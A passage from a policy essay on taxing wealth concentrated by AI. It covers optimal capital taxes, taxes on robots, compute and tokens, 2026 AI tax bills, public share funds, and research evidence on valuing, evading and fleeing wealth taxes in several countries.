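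### The harvesting problem

In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, consumption taxes fail because most wealth grows without anyone spending it. Their model has a single AI entity that owns all the capital, uses some of the output for its own goals and reinvests the rest. This entity could represent autonomous AI systems, or a few human owners who already consume as much as they want. The government takes a fraction t of the capital each year and gives it to people. A higher t gives people more now but leaves less capital to grow, just as a forester who cuts more timber now leaves fewer trees to grow.

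Suppose capital K grows by a factor G each year, after the entity's own spending but before tax. People receive tGK, and the entity keeps (1 − t)GK to build on. After n years, the amount people receive is proportional to

t(1 − t)^n.

A higher tax gives people more at first but leaves less capital to grow, and the loss compounds. The model assumes that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's wellbeing, and that they value each year's wellbeing at β times that of the year before. Adding up the value of all future years, the best tax rate is

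t = 1 − β.

If people value next year's wellbeing 4% less than this year's, β is 0.96 and the best tax is 4%. The growth rate doesn't matter in this simple case because two effects cancel. Faster growth makes waiting more rewarding, but it also makes people richer later, when extra income helps them less. If people care more about spreading consumption evenly over time, the second effect is stronger. In one such example, where capital grows 20% a year before tax, Korinek and Lockwood get a tax of about 11%.

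If $100 trillion of AI capital grows by 20% a year before tax, a 4% tax funds $4.8 trillion in payments to people in the first year, and the annual payment then grows by 15% a year. An 11% tax funds $13.2 trillion at first, but the annual payment grows by only 7% a year. After about 14 years, the 4% tax funds a larger annual payment.

Korinek and Lockwood call this a tax on capital income, but in their equations it falls on the capital itself as well as on the year's return. It is therefore close to an annual wealth tax, with a rate between Warren's 3% and the 5% of Sanders and Khanna. However, Korinek and Lockwood chose the rate to maximise people's wellbeing, not to limit anyone's power. The entity's capital still grows by 15% a year in the example above, and the model assumes that the government can always collect the tax.

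### Taxes on robots, computing power and tokens

A robot tax charges companies for buying or owning machines that replace workers, so it discourages them from automating. A compute tax charges for the hardware or computing power behind AI. Gordon and Patel point out that it discourages the training that makes models better, and that it raises less revenue as training becomes more efficient. A token tax charges for using AI, based on the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. It discourages productive and wasteful uses alike.

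Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI services that consumers buy, such as chatbots and robot cleaners, but exempt business use as long as people consume most of the output. Taxing business use can make the tax build up along a supply chain. If a parts maker, a carmaker and a taxi company each pay a token tax and pass it on, the passenger pays all three. Value-added taxes avoid this by refunding the tax that businesses pay on their purchases.

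Some supporters of taxes on AI want to slow automation. The economist Simon Johnson calls a compute tax a "sensible policy lever" for doing so, as quoted by the Cato Institute (2026), which opposes such taxes. But a tax that greatly reduces the use of AI cannot also raise much money from it. Legislators would also have to define what they are taxing. The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asks "What counts as one robot?" in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026).

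*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) argues for a temporary robot tax. In the paper's model, machines replace workers in routine jobs and make other workers more productive, which widens the wage gap. The government wants to support routine workers but can observe only people's incomes, so if it gave low earners generous support, some skilled workers would work fewer hours to qualify. A robot tax narrows the wage gap directly, so the government can offer more support before this happens.

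| Decade starting in | Best tax on robot purchases |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 5.1% |
| 2028 | 2.2% |
| 2038 | 0.6% |
| Later | Zero |

The rate falls as workers who chose routine jobs before automation retire. Younger people can still choose other work, and supporting routine wages would give them less reason to do so. Rebelo and colleagues report that Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning also arrive at a small positive robot tax using a more general model, and identify conditions under which the tax should fall as automation advances.

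These rates are close to what US companies already pay. Rebelo and colleagues cite an estimate by Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo that the effective tax on income from equipment and software fell from 10% to 5% after the 2017 tax reform. That is equivalent to cutting a tax on robot purchases from 3.8% to 1.8%. Acemoglu and his co-authors argue that the US tax code favours machines over workers. Cutting taxes on employment would be another way to correct this. Abolishing payroll taxes would make workers roughly 15% cheaper to employ, a much larger change than a 2.2% tax on robots.

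The model is about inequality between workers. It assumes that robot makers sell at cost, so nobody becomes a billionaire by owning a robot company. The low tax rates therefore don't settle whether to tax the owners of AI companies.

### The AI tax bills of 2026

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. They would still owe a tax on revenue. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a House bill from Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee that would charge major AI companies 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is more. The rates would rise automatically once unemployment passed 5%, and the money would create jobs in areas such as construction and child care.

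Elizabeth Warren has called for new taxes on wealth and on data centres, based partly on the centres' energy use. Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, proposed a data centre tax in August and published draft legislation in October. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), the legislation would charge data centre operators an excise tax and remove several of their tax breaks, including the faster write-offs known as bonus depreciation. A companion bill would expand unemployment insurance and pay displaced workers while they retrain.

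The Casar and Wyden bills could help people who lose their jobs, but they would do little about concentrated ownership. A data centre tax costs a pension fund and a founder the same amount per share.

### Taxing all capital income

Gordon and Patel, of the Tax Policy Center, would rather strengthen taxes on capital income in general than single out AI. Their options include higher taxes on corporate profits and capital gains, and an end to stepped-up basis, the rule that erases income tax on gains at death. They draw on *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026), which estimates how AI might affect the US federal budget over 30 years if tax and spending policies stay broadly as they are. Federal debt is now 101% of GDP, and official projections put it at 175% in 30 years.

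| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Who gets the extra income | GDP after 30 years | Debt after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | Everyone, in proportion to income | 16% higher | 136% of GDP |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | The richest fifth | 16% higher | 126% |
| Workers lose jobs, but new jobs appear | 0.5 points | The richest fifth | 16% higher | 126% |
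| Many workers lose jobs permanently | 1 point | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 35% higher | 126% |

In the scenario with permanent job losses, extra growth is twice as large, but debt falls no further because the extra income goes to capital. Dynan and colleagues estimate that the government would collect only about 15% of that income. They assume that half comes from new investments taxed at about 10% and half from existing assets and excess profits taxed at 28%, then allow for evasion. If the income went to wages as well as capital, they would apply the richest fifth's average tax rate of 25.9%, and debt would fall to 81% of GDP.

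Gordon and Patel treat the 81% as what taxing capital at ordinary rates could achieve. That is probably too optimistic, because Dynan and colleagues did not model a tax increase, which could reduce investment and growth. Even the smaller improvements in the table depend largely on government spending growing more slowly than the economy, which Congress might not allow. Slower spending growth accounts for 30 of the 39 percentage points by which debt falls when everyone gains. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, a Brookings summary of a separate study, estimates that more defence spending, longer lives and other effects specific to AI could cancel over half the budget gain from a productivity boom.

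Replacing lost wages would also cost far more than current wealth tax proposals would raise. Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying every American $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion. Saez and Zucman estimate that Warren's tax would raise $514 billion in its first year, about a tenth of that.

Michel denies that the tax system favours capital. He says that labour and capital both face top federal rates of about 40% and average rates of about half that, and that letting companies deduct investments immediately is not a subsidy. His point about deductions has a sound basis. Suppose a company invests $100 million and deducts it at a 20% tax rate, saving $20 million, so that it has in effect invested $80 million of its own money. If the project returns $110 million, the company pays $22 million in tax and keeps $88 million, which is a 10% return on its own money, the same as without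 a tax. The government also earns 10% on the $20 million it gave up, as if it owned a fifth of the project.

Such a system leaves the normal return untaxed but takes a fifth of any excess profit. Part of Michel's disagreement with Dynan and colleagues is therefore about whether the normal return should be taxed at all.

Higher rates on capital income would still miss much of the largest fortunes. Dynan and colleagues quote the law professor Zachary Liscow as saying that current taxes reach about 60% of the economic income of the richest 0.1% of Americans. But that group includes more than 100,000 households, most of them far from being billionaires. Dynan and colleagues also cite an estimate that California's billionaires paid individual income tax equal to only 0.2% of their wealth a year from 2023 to 2025.

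### Rents, inheritances and minimum spending

Taxing rents becomes more useful as capital's share of income grows. Korinek and Lockwood list land, radio spectrum, satellite orbits, unique datasets and monopoly profits as possible sources. In principle, a government could tax these rents at close to 100% without discouraging investment.

In practice, a rent is hard to tell from a reward for taking risks. Suppose ten companies each spend $10 billion developing an AI product. Nine fail, and the tenth earns $110 billion. Together the companies earned only 10% on their money, even though the winner's $100 billion profit looks like a windfall. If investors had expected a 90% tax on that profit, they would not have funded any of the companies. A tax on monopoly profits also leaves the monopoly in place and its owner in control.

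An inheritance tax can do more to reduce a family's control of a company, because the whole bill comes at once and heirs may have to sell a large block of shares. Mark Zuckerberg would lose his majority of Meta's votes after selling about 32% of his stake, so a 40% tax paid by selling his shares would end his family's majority. However, the founder keeps full control until death, which could be 40 years away for someone who gets rich from AI now. Trusts and foundations can also keep shares under a family's influence.

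A minimum spending rule would require the very rich to spend a fixed share of their wealth each year. US private foundations already have to pay out about 5% of their assets annually. For someone who would otherwise spend almost nothing, a 5% rule would slow the growth of a fortune about as much as a 5% wealth tax. The rule would raise no revenue by itself, but it would make a consumption tax more effective. The owner of a $10 billion fortune would have to spend $500 million a year, of which $100 million would go to the government under a 25% consumption tax. The rule would have to exclude political donations and newspaper purchases from the required spending, or it could increase the influence of the rich.

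### Public ownership

Korinek and Lockwood favour public funds that own shares in AI companies, because the returns rise automatically if AI transforms the economy. Dynan and colleagues add that public shares may be harder to undo than a tax, since a narrow majority in Congress can cut a tax rate, while giving up the public's shares would face larger political and legal obstacles. Avoidance would also be less of a problem, because companies reduce their tax bills to leave more for shareholders, and the public would be a shareholder.

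OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April 2026, along with taxes on AI-driven returns and automated labour, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks*. The effect of such a fund on inequality depends on how it gets its shares. If it buys them at market prices, the sellers receive equal value in cash, so nobody's fortune shrinks. The public gains only if the shares later earn more than the government's borrowing costs. If the government borrowed $100 billion at 4% and bought AI shares that rose tenfold in ten years, it would make about $850 billion after repaying the loan with interest. If the shares halved over the same period, it would lose about $98 billion.

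Dynan and colleagues suggest starting with modest share purchases now, or passing a law that triggers purchases if capital's share of income passes a set level. The second option might come too late, because investors would probably have pushed up the price of AI shares by then. A fund that bought only listed shares would also miss the early growth of private companies.

Bernie Sanders has proposed taking shares in the biggest AI companies instead of buying them. His bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on their stock and put that stock in a public fund, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). In the LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*, supporters of a similar tax, paid in newly issued shares, cite a 1929 precedent in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells.

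Suppose a company has 100 shares, and its founder owns 60. If it issues 100 new shares to a public fund, the founder's stake falls from 60% to 30%, and the company pays no cash. None of the annual wealth taxes now under debate would cut a founder's ownership so quickly. But founders of future companies might expect the government to do the same to them, which would discourage them as much as the fear of a second levy would.

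If the new shares carry votes, the founder loses control and the government gets half the votes in a company it also regulates. If they don't, the public receives half the profits, but the founder, who now owns 30% of the company, keeps 60% of the votes and so still controls it.

Dynan and colleagues also consider putting shares in individual accounts. One version would give every young adult shares in a broad index fund. That would spread ownership without giving the government control, although the fund's manager would usually cast the shareholder votes. If people could sell their shares freely, those short of money would probably sell first, mostly to people who already owned a lot.

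## Whether a wealth tax can be collected

Unlike a public fund that takes new shares from AI companies, a wealth tax requires the government to know who owns what. The fifth premise of the argument for a wealth tax is that governments can find people's assets, value them and collect the tax before the owners move where they can't be taxed.

Wealth can go untaxed in four ways. Suppose a founder owns $8 billion of shares in a private company, $1.5 billion of listed shares and $500 million in a foreign account. A 2% tax with no exemption should raise $200 million from her.

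| Leak | What happens | Tax bill |
|---|---|---|
| Undervaluation | The tax authority counts the private company at 70% of its value | $152 million |
| Legal restructuring | She moves the listed shares into a company that the law exempts | $170 million |
| Hiding | She leaves the foreign account off her tax return | $190 million |
| Moving away | She becomes a resident of another country | Nothing |

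The first three together reduce the bill to $112 million, so the 2% tax works like one of about 1.1%.

### Valuing private companies

For a listed company, the tax authority multiplies the share price by the number of shares. A private company has no market share price, so Norway uses the book value of the company's assets minus its debts. *Curbing Tax Flight?* (Blandhol, 2025) cites an estimate that this method valued unlisted Norwegian shares at about 70% of their market value on average in 2021. *Personal Holding Companies, Tax Progressivity, and Inequality* (Ring, Seim and Zucman, 2026) puts the figure at only 10%. Part of the gap may arise because the estimates cover different companies. A small property firm is worth little more than its buildings, while a successful founder's company can be worth many times what it paid for its equipment. Norway's 2022 top rate of 1.1% is equivalent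 to 0.77% of market value under the first estimate and 0.11% under the second.

Another method starts from the prices of similar companies. In *Taxing Top Wealth*, Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues (2024) valued private Swedish companies using similar companies' ratios of price to profits, sales and assets, then took off 10% because private shares are harder to sell. If a company makes a $20 million profit and similar ones sell for 15 times their profit, it is worth $300 million, or $270 million after the discount.

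Neither method works well for a young AI company. It may own little besides software, so its book value is close to zero. It may have no profit to multiply, and the ratio of price to sales varies widely. With sales of $50 million, it is worth $500 million at ten times sales and $2 billion at 40 times. The price in its last funding round is better evidence, but it may be a year old. New investors also often get rights that the founder's shares lack, such as being repaid first if the company fails.

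The founder of a young company also has a harder time finding the cash to pay the tax. If she owns 40% of a company valued at $2 billion, a 2% tax costs her $16 million a year, while her salary might be $300,000. If the company fails after a year, she will have paid $16 million in tax on wealth she was never able to spend.

One remedy is to let her pay in shares. Under a 2% tax with no threshold, she gives up 2% of her shares and nobody has to know what they are worth. With a threshold H and a fortune V held entirely in the company, she owes a fraction

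t(1 − H/V)

of her shares. If the tax is 2% above $50 million, that is 1% of her shares when they are worth $100 million, 1.9% at $1 billion and 1.95% at $2 billion. The valuation therefore matters a lot just above the threshold and hardly at all for the largest fortunes. The government would have to insist on the same kind of shares that the founder holds, or the company could create a less valuable kind for paying tax.

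A second remedy is to defer the tax until the founder sells her shares. The government then takes a fraction 1 − (1 − t)^n of the proceeds, where t is the annual tax rate and n is the number of years she has owed the tax. After ten years at 2%, this is 18.3%. If the company fails, she owes nothing. But the government may wait a decade for its money, and she has a reason to keep her shares in the hope that a later government will cancel the debt.

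The tax authority could also accept a rough value now and correct it later. Suppose an owner declares her shares at $200 million for five years and then sells them for $2 billion. If the authority assumes that the value grew by the same percentage each year, she should have paid about $98 million but paid only $20 million, so she owes the other $78 million plus interest. An owner who never sells escapes the correction unless death or emigration also triggers it.

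The Hoover Institution's *Wealth Taxation*, a collection of work by critics of the tax, argues that revenue estimates are not credible because they depend on untested assumptions about valuation and behaviour. The criticism is fair for estimates that count private companies at full market value from the first year, since even Norway, which has some of the best records in the world, counts them at far less.

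### Exemptions and holding companies

Sweden taxed wealth until 2007, and in the tax's last years the rate was 1.5% above a threshold. According to Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues, the richest 2% of households paid only about 0.5% of their net wealth. The law exempted pension savings, art, jewellery and shares in smaller listed companies, and it counted real estate at 75% of its value and most listed shares at 80%. Most importantly, it exempted any private business in which the owner held more than 25%.

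An owner could therefore try to shelter cash from the tax by putting it into the business. Swedish officials required proof that the business needed the cash. Under one rule of thumb, a company with $10 million of short-term debts could hold $20 million in cash and similar assets, and anything above that counted as the owner's personal wealth.

A personal holding company is a more common form of restructuring. Ring and colleagues define it as a company in which five or fewer people own more than half the stock and which gets more than 60% of its income from investments. Suppose a founder's company pays a $10 million dividend. In 2022 Norway taxed dividends at 35.2%, so she would owe $3.52 million if the money came to her directly. If the dividend goes to her holding company, she usually owes nothing until she takes the money out, and the holding company can reinvest the whole $10 million.

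Ring and colleagues used 20 years of records from Sweden and Norway to study companies whose output suddenly rose. These companies paid larger dividends, but about half of the extra money went to holding companies and was still there at least four years later. Over two decades, moderately wealthy owners took out 50% to 60% of the income they had kept in companies, while the richest 0.0005%, roughly the dollar billionaires, took out 15% to 20%. The upper middle class paid about 50% of its income in taxes of all kinds, compared with 15% to 20% for this top group.

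A wealth tax should reach the owners in these examples, who are avoiding income tax, because shares in a holding company are part of net worth. Norway's wealth tax captures little of this wealth because it values private companies so low. Ring and colleagues conclude that a tax on full market value would be an effective backstop to the income tax. Less income may escape tax this way in the United States, which has penalised personal holding companies since 1934, after the *New York Times* revealed that J.P. Morgan had paid no income tax in 1931 and 1932.

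### How much reported wealth responds to the tax

Researchers can use tax records to compare the wealth people report before and after a change in the tax, or on either side of a threshold. Their estimates of how much reported wealth responds to the tax differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

The lowest estimates come from Sweden. In *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes*, Seim (2017) estimates that when the share of wealth left after tax falls by 1%, taxable wealth falls by 0.09% to 0.27%. For someone facing the full 1.5% rate, the reduction is at most about 0.4%. Seim compared what people declared with asset data that the tax agency did not have, and found that about a third of the response came from understated values. Other comparisons suggested that people were evading and avoiding the tax rather than saving less. An early draft, *Real or Evasion Responses to the Wealth Tax?* (Seim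 2012), explains the main method. If people adjust their reports to escape the tax, an unusual number will declare wealth just below the threshold, and the size of this cluster shows how strongly they respond. In the draft, Seim also linked tax returns to army enlistment tests and found that people with higher cognitive ability responded more.

The response was far larger in Switzerland, where cantons set their own wealth tax rates. *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes* (Brülhart, Gruber, Krapf and Schmidheiny, 2022) found that cutting the tax rate by one percentage point raised reported wealth by at least 43% after six years. In two cantons with detailed records, 24% of the effect came from people moving and 20% from higher house prices. Extra saving could explain only a small part of the rest, so evasion was the most likely cause of the remainder.

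Both results can be right because the tax systems and the methods differ. Swedish banks reported their customers' assets to the tax authority, so most people could not hide them, whereas Swiss banks did not, so a taxpayer could leave an account off the return. The Swedish estimate also measures small adjustments near a threshold, while the Swiss one includes six years of moving, saving and changing asset prices.

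Reporting by banks may not be enough if the tax authority makes little use of it. Saez and Seim studied changes in how Sweden collected its wealth tax and found that the effect was comparatively small when banks began reporting financial wealth in 1986. In 1997 the authority began printing the reported figures on the tax returns of people above the threshold. The number of taxpayers slightly above the threshold immediately doubled, and the total number of wealth taxpayers rose by almost 20%. An earlier change to the returns had roughly halved the number just above the threshold. But Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues cite evidence that evasion was common among the very richest Swedes, who can more easily hold assets that no Swedish bank reports.

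Colombia relied more on taxpayers' own declarations. Juliana Londoño-Vélez and Javier Ávila-Mahecha studied its wealth tax using tax records and the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about offshore companies. Colombia taxed a person's whole wealth once it passed a threshold, so one extra peso could produce a large bill. Many people reported wealth just below the thresholds, mainly by understating assets that no third party reported to the tax authority and by overstating debts. Some of the richest moved assets offshore. In *Even Where They Still Exist, Wealth Taxes Are Costly*, Michel (2026) cites Colombia, Norway and Spain as evidence of widespread avoidance. His case is strong for Colombia, but part of the problem came from its thresholds and weak reporting, which a government can change.

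Taxable wealth can respond strongly to a tax rate for reasons other than evasion. When one Norwegian municipality cut its wealth tax rate, average taxable wealth there rose by 66.6% for each percentage point of the cut, according to *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxation*. Norwegian banks report their customers' wealth, so little of the increase could have come from people hiding less. The main cause was rich people moving in from elsewhere in Norway, which would not affect a national tax.

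The Swiss estimate can give a rough idea of the tax rate that would raise the most revenue. If a canton cuts its tax from 0.5% to 0.4%, reported wealth rises by about 4%, but revenue still falls by about 17%. If people responded just as strongly at much higher rates, which nobody has tested, revenue would peak at a rate of about 2.8%, or 3.7% excluding taxpayers' moves. A 5% tax on billionaires would then raise less than one at the peak rate, unless the government had much better information than the Swiss cantons.

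Evidence from Denmark concerns the very rich more directly. *Wealth Taxation and Wealth Accumulation* (Jakobsen, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2019) studies a reform that began in 1989 and cut one of the world's highest wealth tax rates from 2.2% to 1%. The reform affected some rich households more than others, so the researchers could compare how their wealth changed afterwards. Lower taxes led to more wealth, and the effect was larger for the very wealthy than for the moderately wealthy.

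Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues use these Danish estimates to calculate how much a government loses of each extra dollar that a wealth tax would raise if nobody reacted to it. They calculate that it loses 54 cents because people who stay in the country save less, invest differently, or avoid or evade the tax, and another 22 cents because some people leave. If the two losses simply add up, the government keeps about 24 cents.

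### When the owners leave

An annual wealth tax usually depends on where the owner lives, while corporate and property taxes mostly depend on where the capital is. A Norwegian resident owes wealth tax on shares in an American company as well as on a house in Oslo, and can reduce the bill by moving abroad but not by moving a factory there. Kleven and Landais's research review, *Taxation and Migration*, also separates the mobility of people from the mobility of wealth. Its examples of people who moved include the Rolling Stones, who left England for France in the early 1970s because of very high top tax rates.

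Spain shows how easily people move within a country. It brought back its wealth tax in 2011, and every region except Madrid charged a positive rate. *Paraísos Fiscales, Wealth Taxation, and Mobility* (Agrawal, Foremny and Martínez-Toledano) finds that after five years, the number of wealthy people in Madrid had risen by 10% relative to other regions, while smaller differences between the other regions had no effect. The Public Policy Institute (2025) at Lisbon's Nova business school points out that Madrid's zero rate also meant rich residents did not have to file a wealth tax return. A region that cuts its rate from 1% to 0.5% still receives returns showing what its residents own.

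The people who moved to Madrid also began paying their income tax there. In *Wealth Tax Mobility and Tax Coordination*, Agrawal, Foremny and Martínez-Toledano (2025) estimate that the moves cost six times as much in income tax as in wealth tax. Madrid's income tax revenue rose by 5%, while the other regions lost about 2.5%. Yet they find that Madrid could raise more in total by agreeing to the same positive wealth tax rate as the other regions.

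Moving to another country is harder. Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues studied Sweden's repeal of its wealth tax in January 2007, which followed a surprise election result. Among people who had paid the tax, the chance of leaving Sweden fell by 30% compared with people who had not. But only about 0.2% of the richest tenth had been emigrating each year, compared with 0.65% of the poorer half. In the published version (2026), they conclude that a tax increase of one percentage point eventually reduces the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2%.

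Sweden exempted most founders' companies, so its founders had less to gain by leaving. But Denmark taxed business assets in full, and the researchers found similar responses there.

When an owner who paid the Swedish wealth tax emigrated, the owner's companies employed 33% fewer people and paid 51% less tax, mostly because some of the companies closed. Other Swedish firms absorbed 45% of the closed companies, and the employees suffered only limited lasting losses. Across the whole economy, the emigration caused by a one-percentage-point increase in the tax reduced employment by 0.02%, investment by 0.07% and output by 0.10%.

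### Departures from Norway since 2022

Norway has provided a more recent test. In November 2021 a new government announced that it would raise the wealth tax rate from 0.85% to 0.95%, and to 1.1% on wealth above 20 million kroner, or about $2 million. It also raised the dividend tax. Blandhol compared households worth more than 100 million kroner with households worth 15 to 25 million, whose average tax rate hardly changed. In the richer group, the share leaving Norway rose from 0.2% a year to more than 2% in 2022.

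Taken at face value, this response is about 60 times as strong as the Swedish one. Blandhol treats it as an upper limit, partly because people may have hurried to leave before Norway tightened its rules on emigrants' capital gains in November 2022. Communication is also cheaper than it was in the 1990s, which makes it easier to run a Norwegian company from Switzerland.

*Taxing Entrepreneurial Wealth* (Ring, 2026) follows the departures over a longer period. Ring estimates that at most 100 people left because of the reforms of 2021 to 2024, mostly from the richest 0.1% and mostly in 2022 and 2023. Wealth tax revenue rose by 71.5% between 2021 and 2024, and would have risen by 75% without these departures. He found no significant departure of startup founders or inventors, and the emigrants' companies did not cut investment.

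The two studies imply roughly similar revenue losses so far, but their long-run predictions differ. Blandhol finds that the households that left in 2022 had paid about 2.3% of wealth tax revenue, and Ring's figures imply a loss of 2% by 2024. In Blandhol's model of the economy, the reform eventually reduces wealth tax revenue by more than 80%, mainly because entrepreneurs keep leaving. If 2% of the richest households left every year and none returned, a third would be gone after 20 years, compared with 4% at the old rate of 0.2%.

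Ring found that most departures came in the first two years, which makes the 80% look much too high. But his data cannot establish the long-run effect, and Norwegian politicians still disagree about it. In August 2026 Nikolai Astrup of the Conservative party warned that more and more wealthy Norwegians were moving to Switzerland and said it was probably too late to get them back, according to a Danish newspaper (Elmelund, 2026, *Slår alarm*). His warning is much weaker evidence than tax records, but a new wave of departures in 2026 would fall outside the period Ring studied.

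Norway's rates are also far below those in some American proposals. None of these studies shows what billionaires would do to escape a tax of 5% or 6% a year. Economists dispute how many billionaires left California before its 2026 vote, and leaving a state is easier than leaving a country.

### Exit taxes and taxation by citizenship

An exit tax makes leaving more expensive, usually by taxing emigrants as if they had sold their assets on the day they left. If a founder paid $1 million for shares now worth $1 billion, a 30% exit tax on the gain costs her about $300 million. An exit tax raises the same valuation and cash problems as the wealth tax, so governments often let people pay later.

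Generous deferral can defeat the purpose of an exit tax. Until November 2022, Norwegians could leave with untaxed gains, return after five years and sell their shares tax-free. The government then ended that exemption but still let emigrants postpone the tax indefinitely. In 2024 it limited the delay to 12 years.

In Blandhol's model, an exit tax that charges emigrating owners just 1% of their company's market value reduces departures, especially among productive entrepreneurs, and turns the wealth tax's effect on output from negative to positive. Someone who would have paid a wealth tax of 1.1% a year for 20 years saves about 20% of their fortune by leaving, so a 1% exit tax should mainly stop people who were almost indifferent about going. A much higher exit tax would stop more people but might discourage entrepreneurs from settling in the country at all. An exit tax of any size doesn't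 affect founders who leave while their company is still worth little.

A government can also keep taxing people for some years after they leave. Sweden treated emigrants as residents for five years if they kept strong economic ties to the country, though it enforced the wealth tax on them weakly. A person who leaves Norway normally remains liable for three years, but a treaty with Switzerland ends the liability on the first day. This exception helps explain why so many rich Norwegians choose Switzerland, and ending it would require changing the treaty.

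The United States taxes its citizens' income wherever they live. If it taxed wealth the same way, a founder who moved to Monaco would still owe the full amount unless she gave up her citizenship. Rich people who do that already face an exit tax on their unrealised gains, and earlier versions of Elizabeth Warren's wealth tax would have added a 40% charge on their net worth above $50 million. The United States can tax citizens abroad because it has spent years pressing foreign banks to report Americans' accounts. A small country would struggle to do the same, and taxing by citizenship would not reach foreign founders living in America once they went home.

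### Why automation could make capital more mobile

Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would make capital much harder to tax in any one country. Machines are mostly fixed in place, but their owners can stop replacing them and build the next ones elsewhere. Suppose an investor has $100 of machines in each of two countries. One country raises its tax, and the investor puts all new investment in the other. If capital earns a return r and the investor reinvests everything, the low-tax country has

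200(1 + r)^n − 100

dollars of machines after n years, and the high-tax country still has $100. At a return of 5%, the low-tax country has twice as much after a little over eight years, which Trammell and Patel round to a decade. At a return of 100%, it passes that point within the first year.

This happens faster when machines wear out or become obsolete, because the stock in the high-tax country shrinks. The table assumes the return is what remains after owners have replaced lost value.

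| Return | Value that machines lose each year | Time until the low-tax country has twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 8.3 years |
| 5% | 10% | 2.6 years |
| 5% | 30% | 1 year |
| 100% | None | 7 months |

The third row uses Albrecht's hypothetical depreciation rate for AI hardware. Rapid obsolescence could therefore make capital very mobile even if automation never brings explosive growth.

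Trammell and Patel give two more reasons. Today a factory needs workers with the right skills, which limits where its owner can build it, but a robot factory could operate in an unpopulated region. New technology might also let capital work in international waters or in space, outside every country's jurisdiction.

All this threatens a wealth tax on residents less than it threatens corporate taxes and other taxes levied where capital is located, because residents still owe the wealth tax when their machines move. Trammell and Patel note that people care much more about where they live than about where their capital is. But automation could make it easier for owners to leave. After an owner emigrated between 2016 and 2020, a Norwegian company's revenue fell by an average of 12.6% relative to companies whose owners stayed. In Blandhol's model, such losses come from the difficulty of managing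 a company from a distance. If AI systems ran the company, an owner might be able to move to Zurich without losing any revenue.

### International agreements

If every country charged the same wealth tax, people could not reduce it by moving. Short of that, governments can share information. More than 100 jurisdictions now automatically send each other details of foreigners' bank accounts, which makes it harder to hide money abroad. However, the United States does not take part, and the reports generally leave out real estate and art.

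Countries have made much less progress on tax rates. In November 2024, under Brazil's presidency, the leaders of the G20 group of large economies promised to cooperate to tax the very rich effectively, while respecting each country's right to set its own taxes. They did not agree on a rate or a deadline. The United States, which holds the presidency in 2026, chose deregulation, energy and new technology as its main themes instead.

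The United Nations is negotiating a framework convention on tax cooperation whose terms of reference include the effective taxation of very wealthy people. The United States walked out of the talks in February 2025. The text is due in 2027, and countries would still have to ratify it and agree on any actual tax. As of late 2026, no treaty requires a country to tax large fortunes.

Zucman's plan for a 2% minimum tax does not need every country to join, because participating countries could impose stronger exit taxes on people who leave. They could also put economic pressure on tax havens, which are small enough today that sanctions would hurt them far more than the countries imposing them. Trammell and Patel expect this advantage to disappear under full automation. A haven that attracted most of the world's new machines could soon have a larger economy than all the countries trying to punish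 it, and perhaps a stronger army. In response, they offer only a "tenuous hope" that AI will help governments detect cheating and make binding commitments to each other.

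## Historical arguments against taxation

The sixth premise is that a wealth tax, even one governments can collect, restrains nobody unless a legislature passes it and later legislatures keep it. People have used the same few arguments against taxes for centuries, and nearly all of them reappeared in the 2026 debate over California's Proposition 40.

### Consent

In 1634 Charles I of England, who had ruled without Parliament for five years, ordered ports and coastal counties to pay for warships. Earlier kings had made such demands in wartime, but England was at peace, and in 1635 Charles extended "ship money" to inland counties. John Hampden, a rich Buckinghamshire landowner, refused to pay 20 shillings. The judges found for the king in 1638, but only by seven to five, and by 1639 most people had stopped paying. Parliament declared the levy illegal in 1641, a year before the civil war began.

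Hampden could easily have paid ship money, but he objected that a king who could raise one tax without Parliament could raise any tax. Parliament then taxed far more heavily than Charles had. Ship money brought in about £200,000 a year at its peak, while Parliament set its 1645 levy for the New Model Army at about £53,000 a month, or more than £600,000 a year.

American colonists objected to being taxed by a Parliament in which they had no members. Parliament taxed their newspapers and legal documents in 1765 and repealed the tax a year later, after riots and boycotts. A small duty on tea remained in 1773, when Parliament made legal tea cheaper by letting the East India Company ship it straight to America. Protesters in Boston threw more than 300 chests of it into the harbour anyway. Resistance to taxes continued after independence, and in 1786 farmers in Massachusetts took up arms, partly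 against taxes that their own elected legislature had passed.

Billionaires can vote, so they cannot make Hampden's argument as he made it. They argue instead that almost nobody who votes for the tax will pay it. Proposition 40 would have applied to about 200 people (Goldwasser, 2026, *California's Prop 40 would tax about 200 billionaires to fund healthcare*), in a state with more than 20 million registered voters. Voters usually limit a tax because they have to pay it themselves. Almost none of them would pay this one, so the remaining limits are the courts, the threat that billionaires will leave, and the billionaires' own political spending.

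### Unfair burdens

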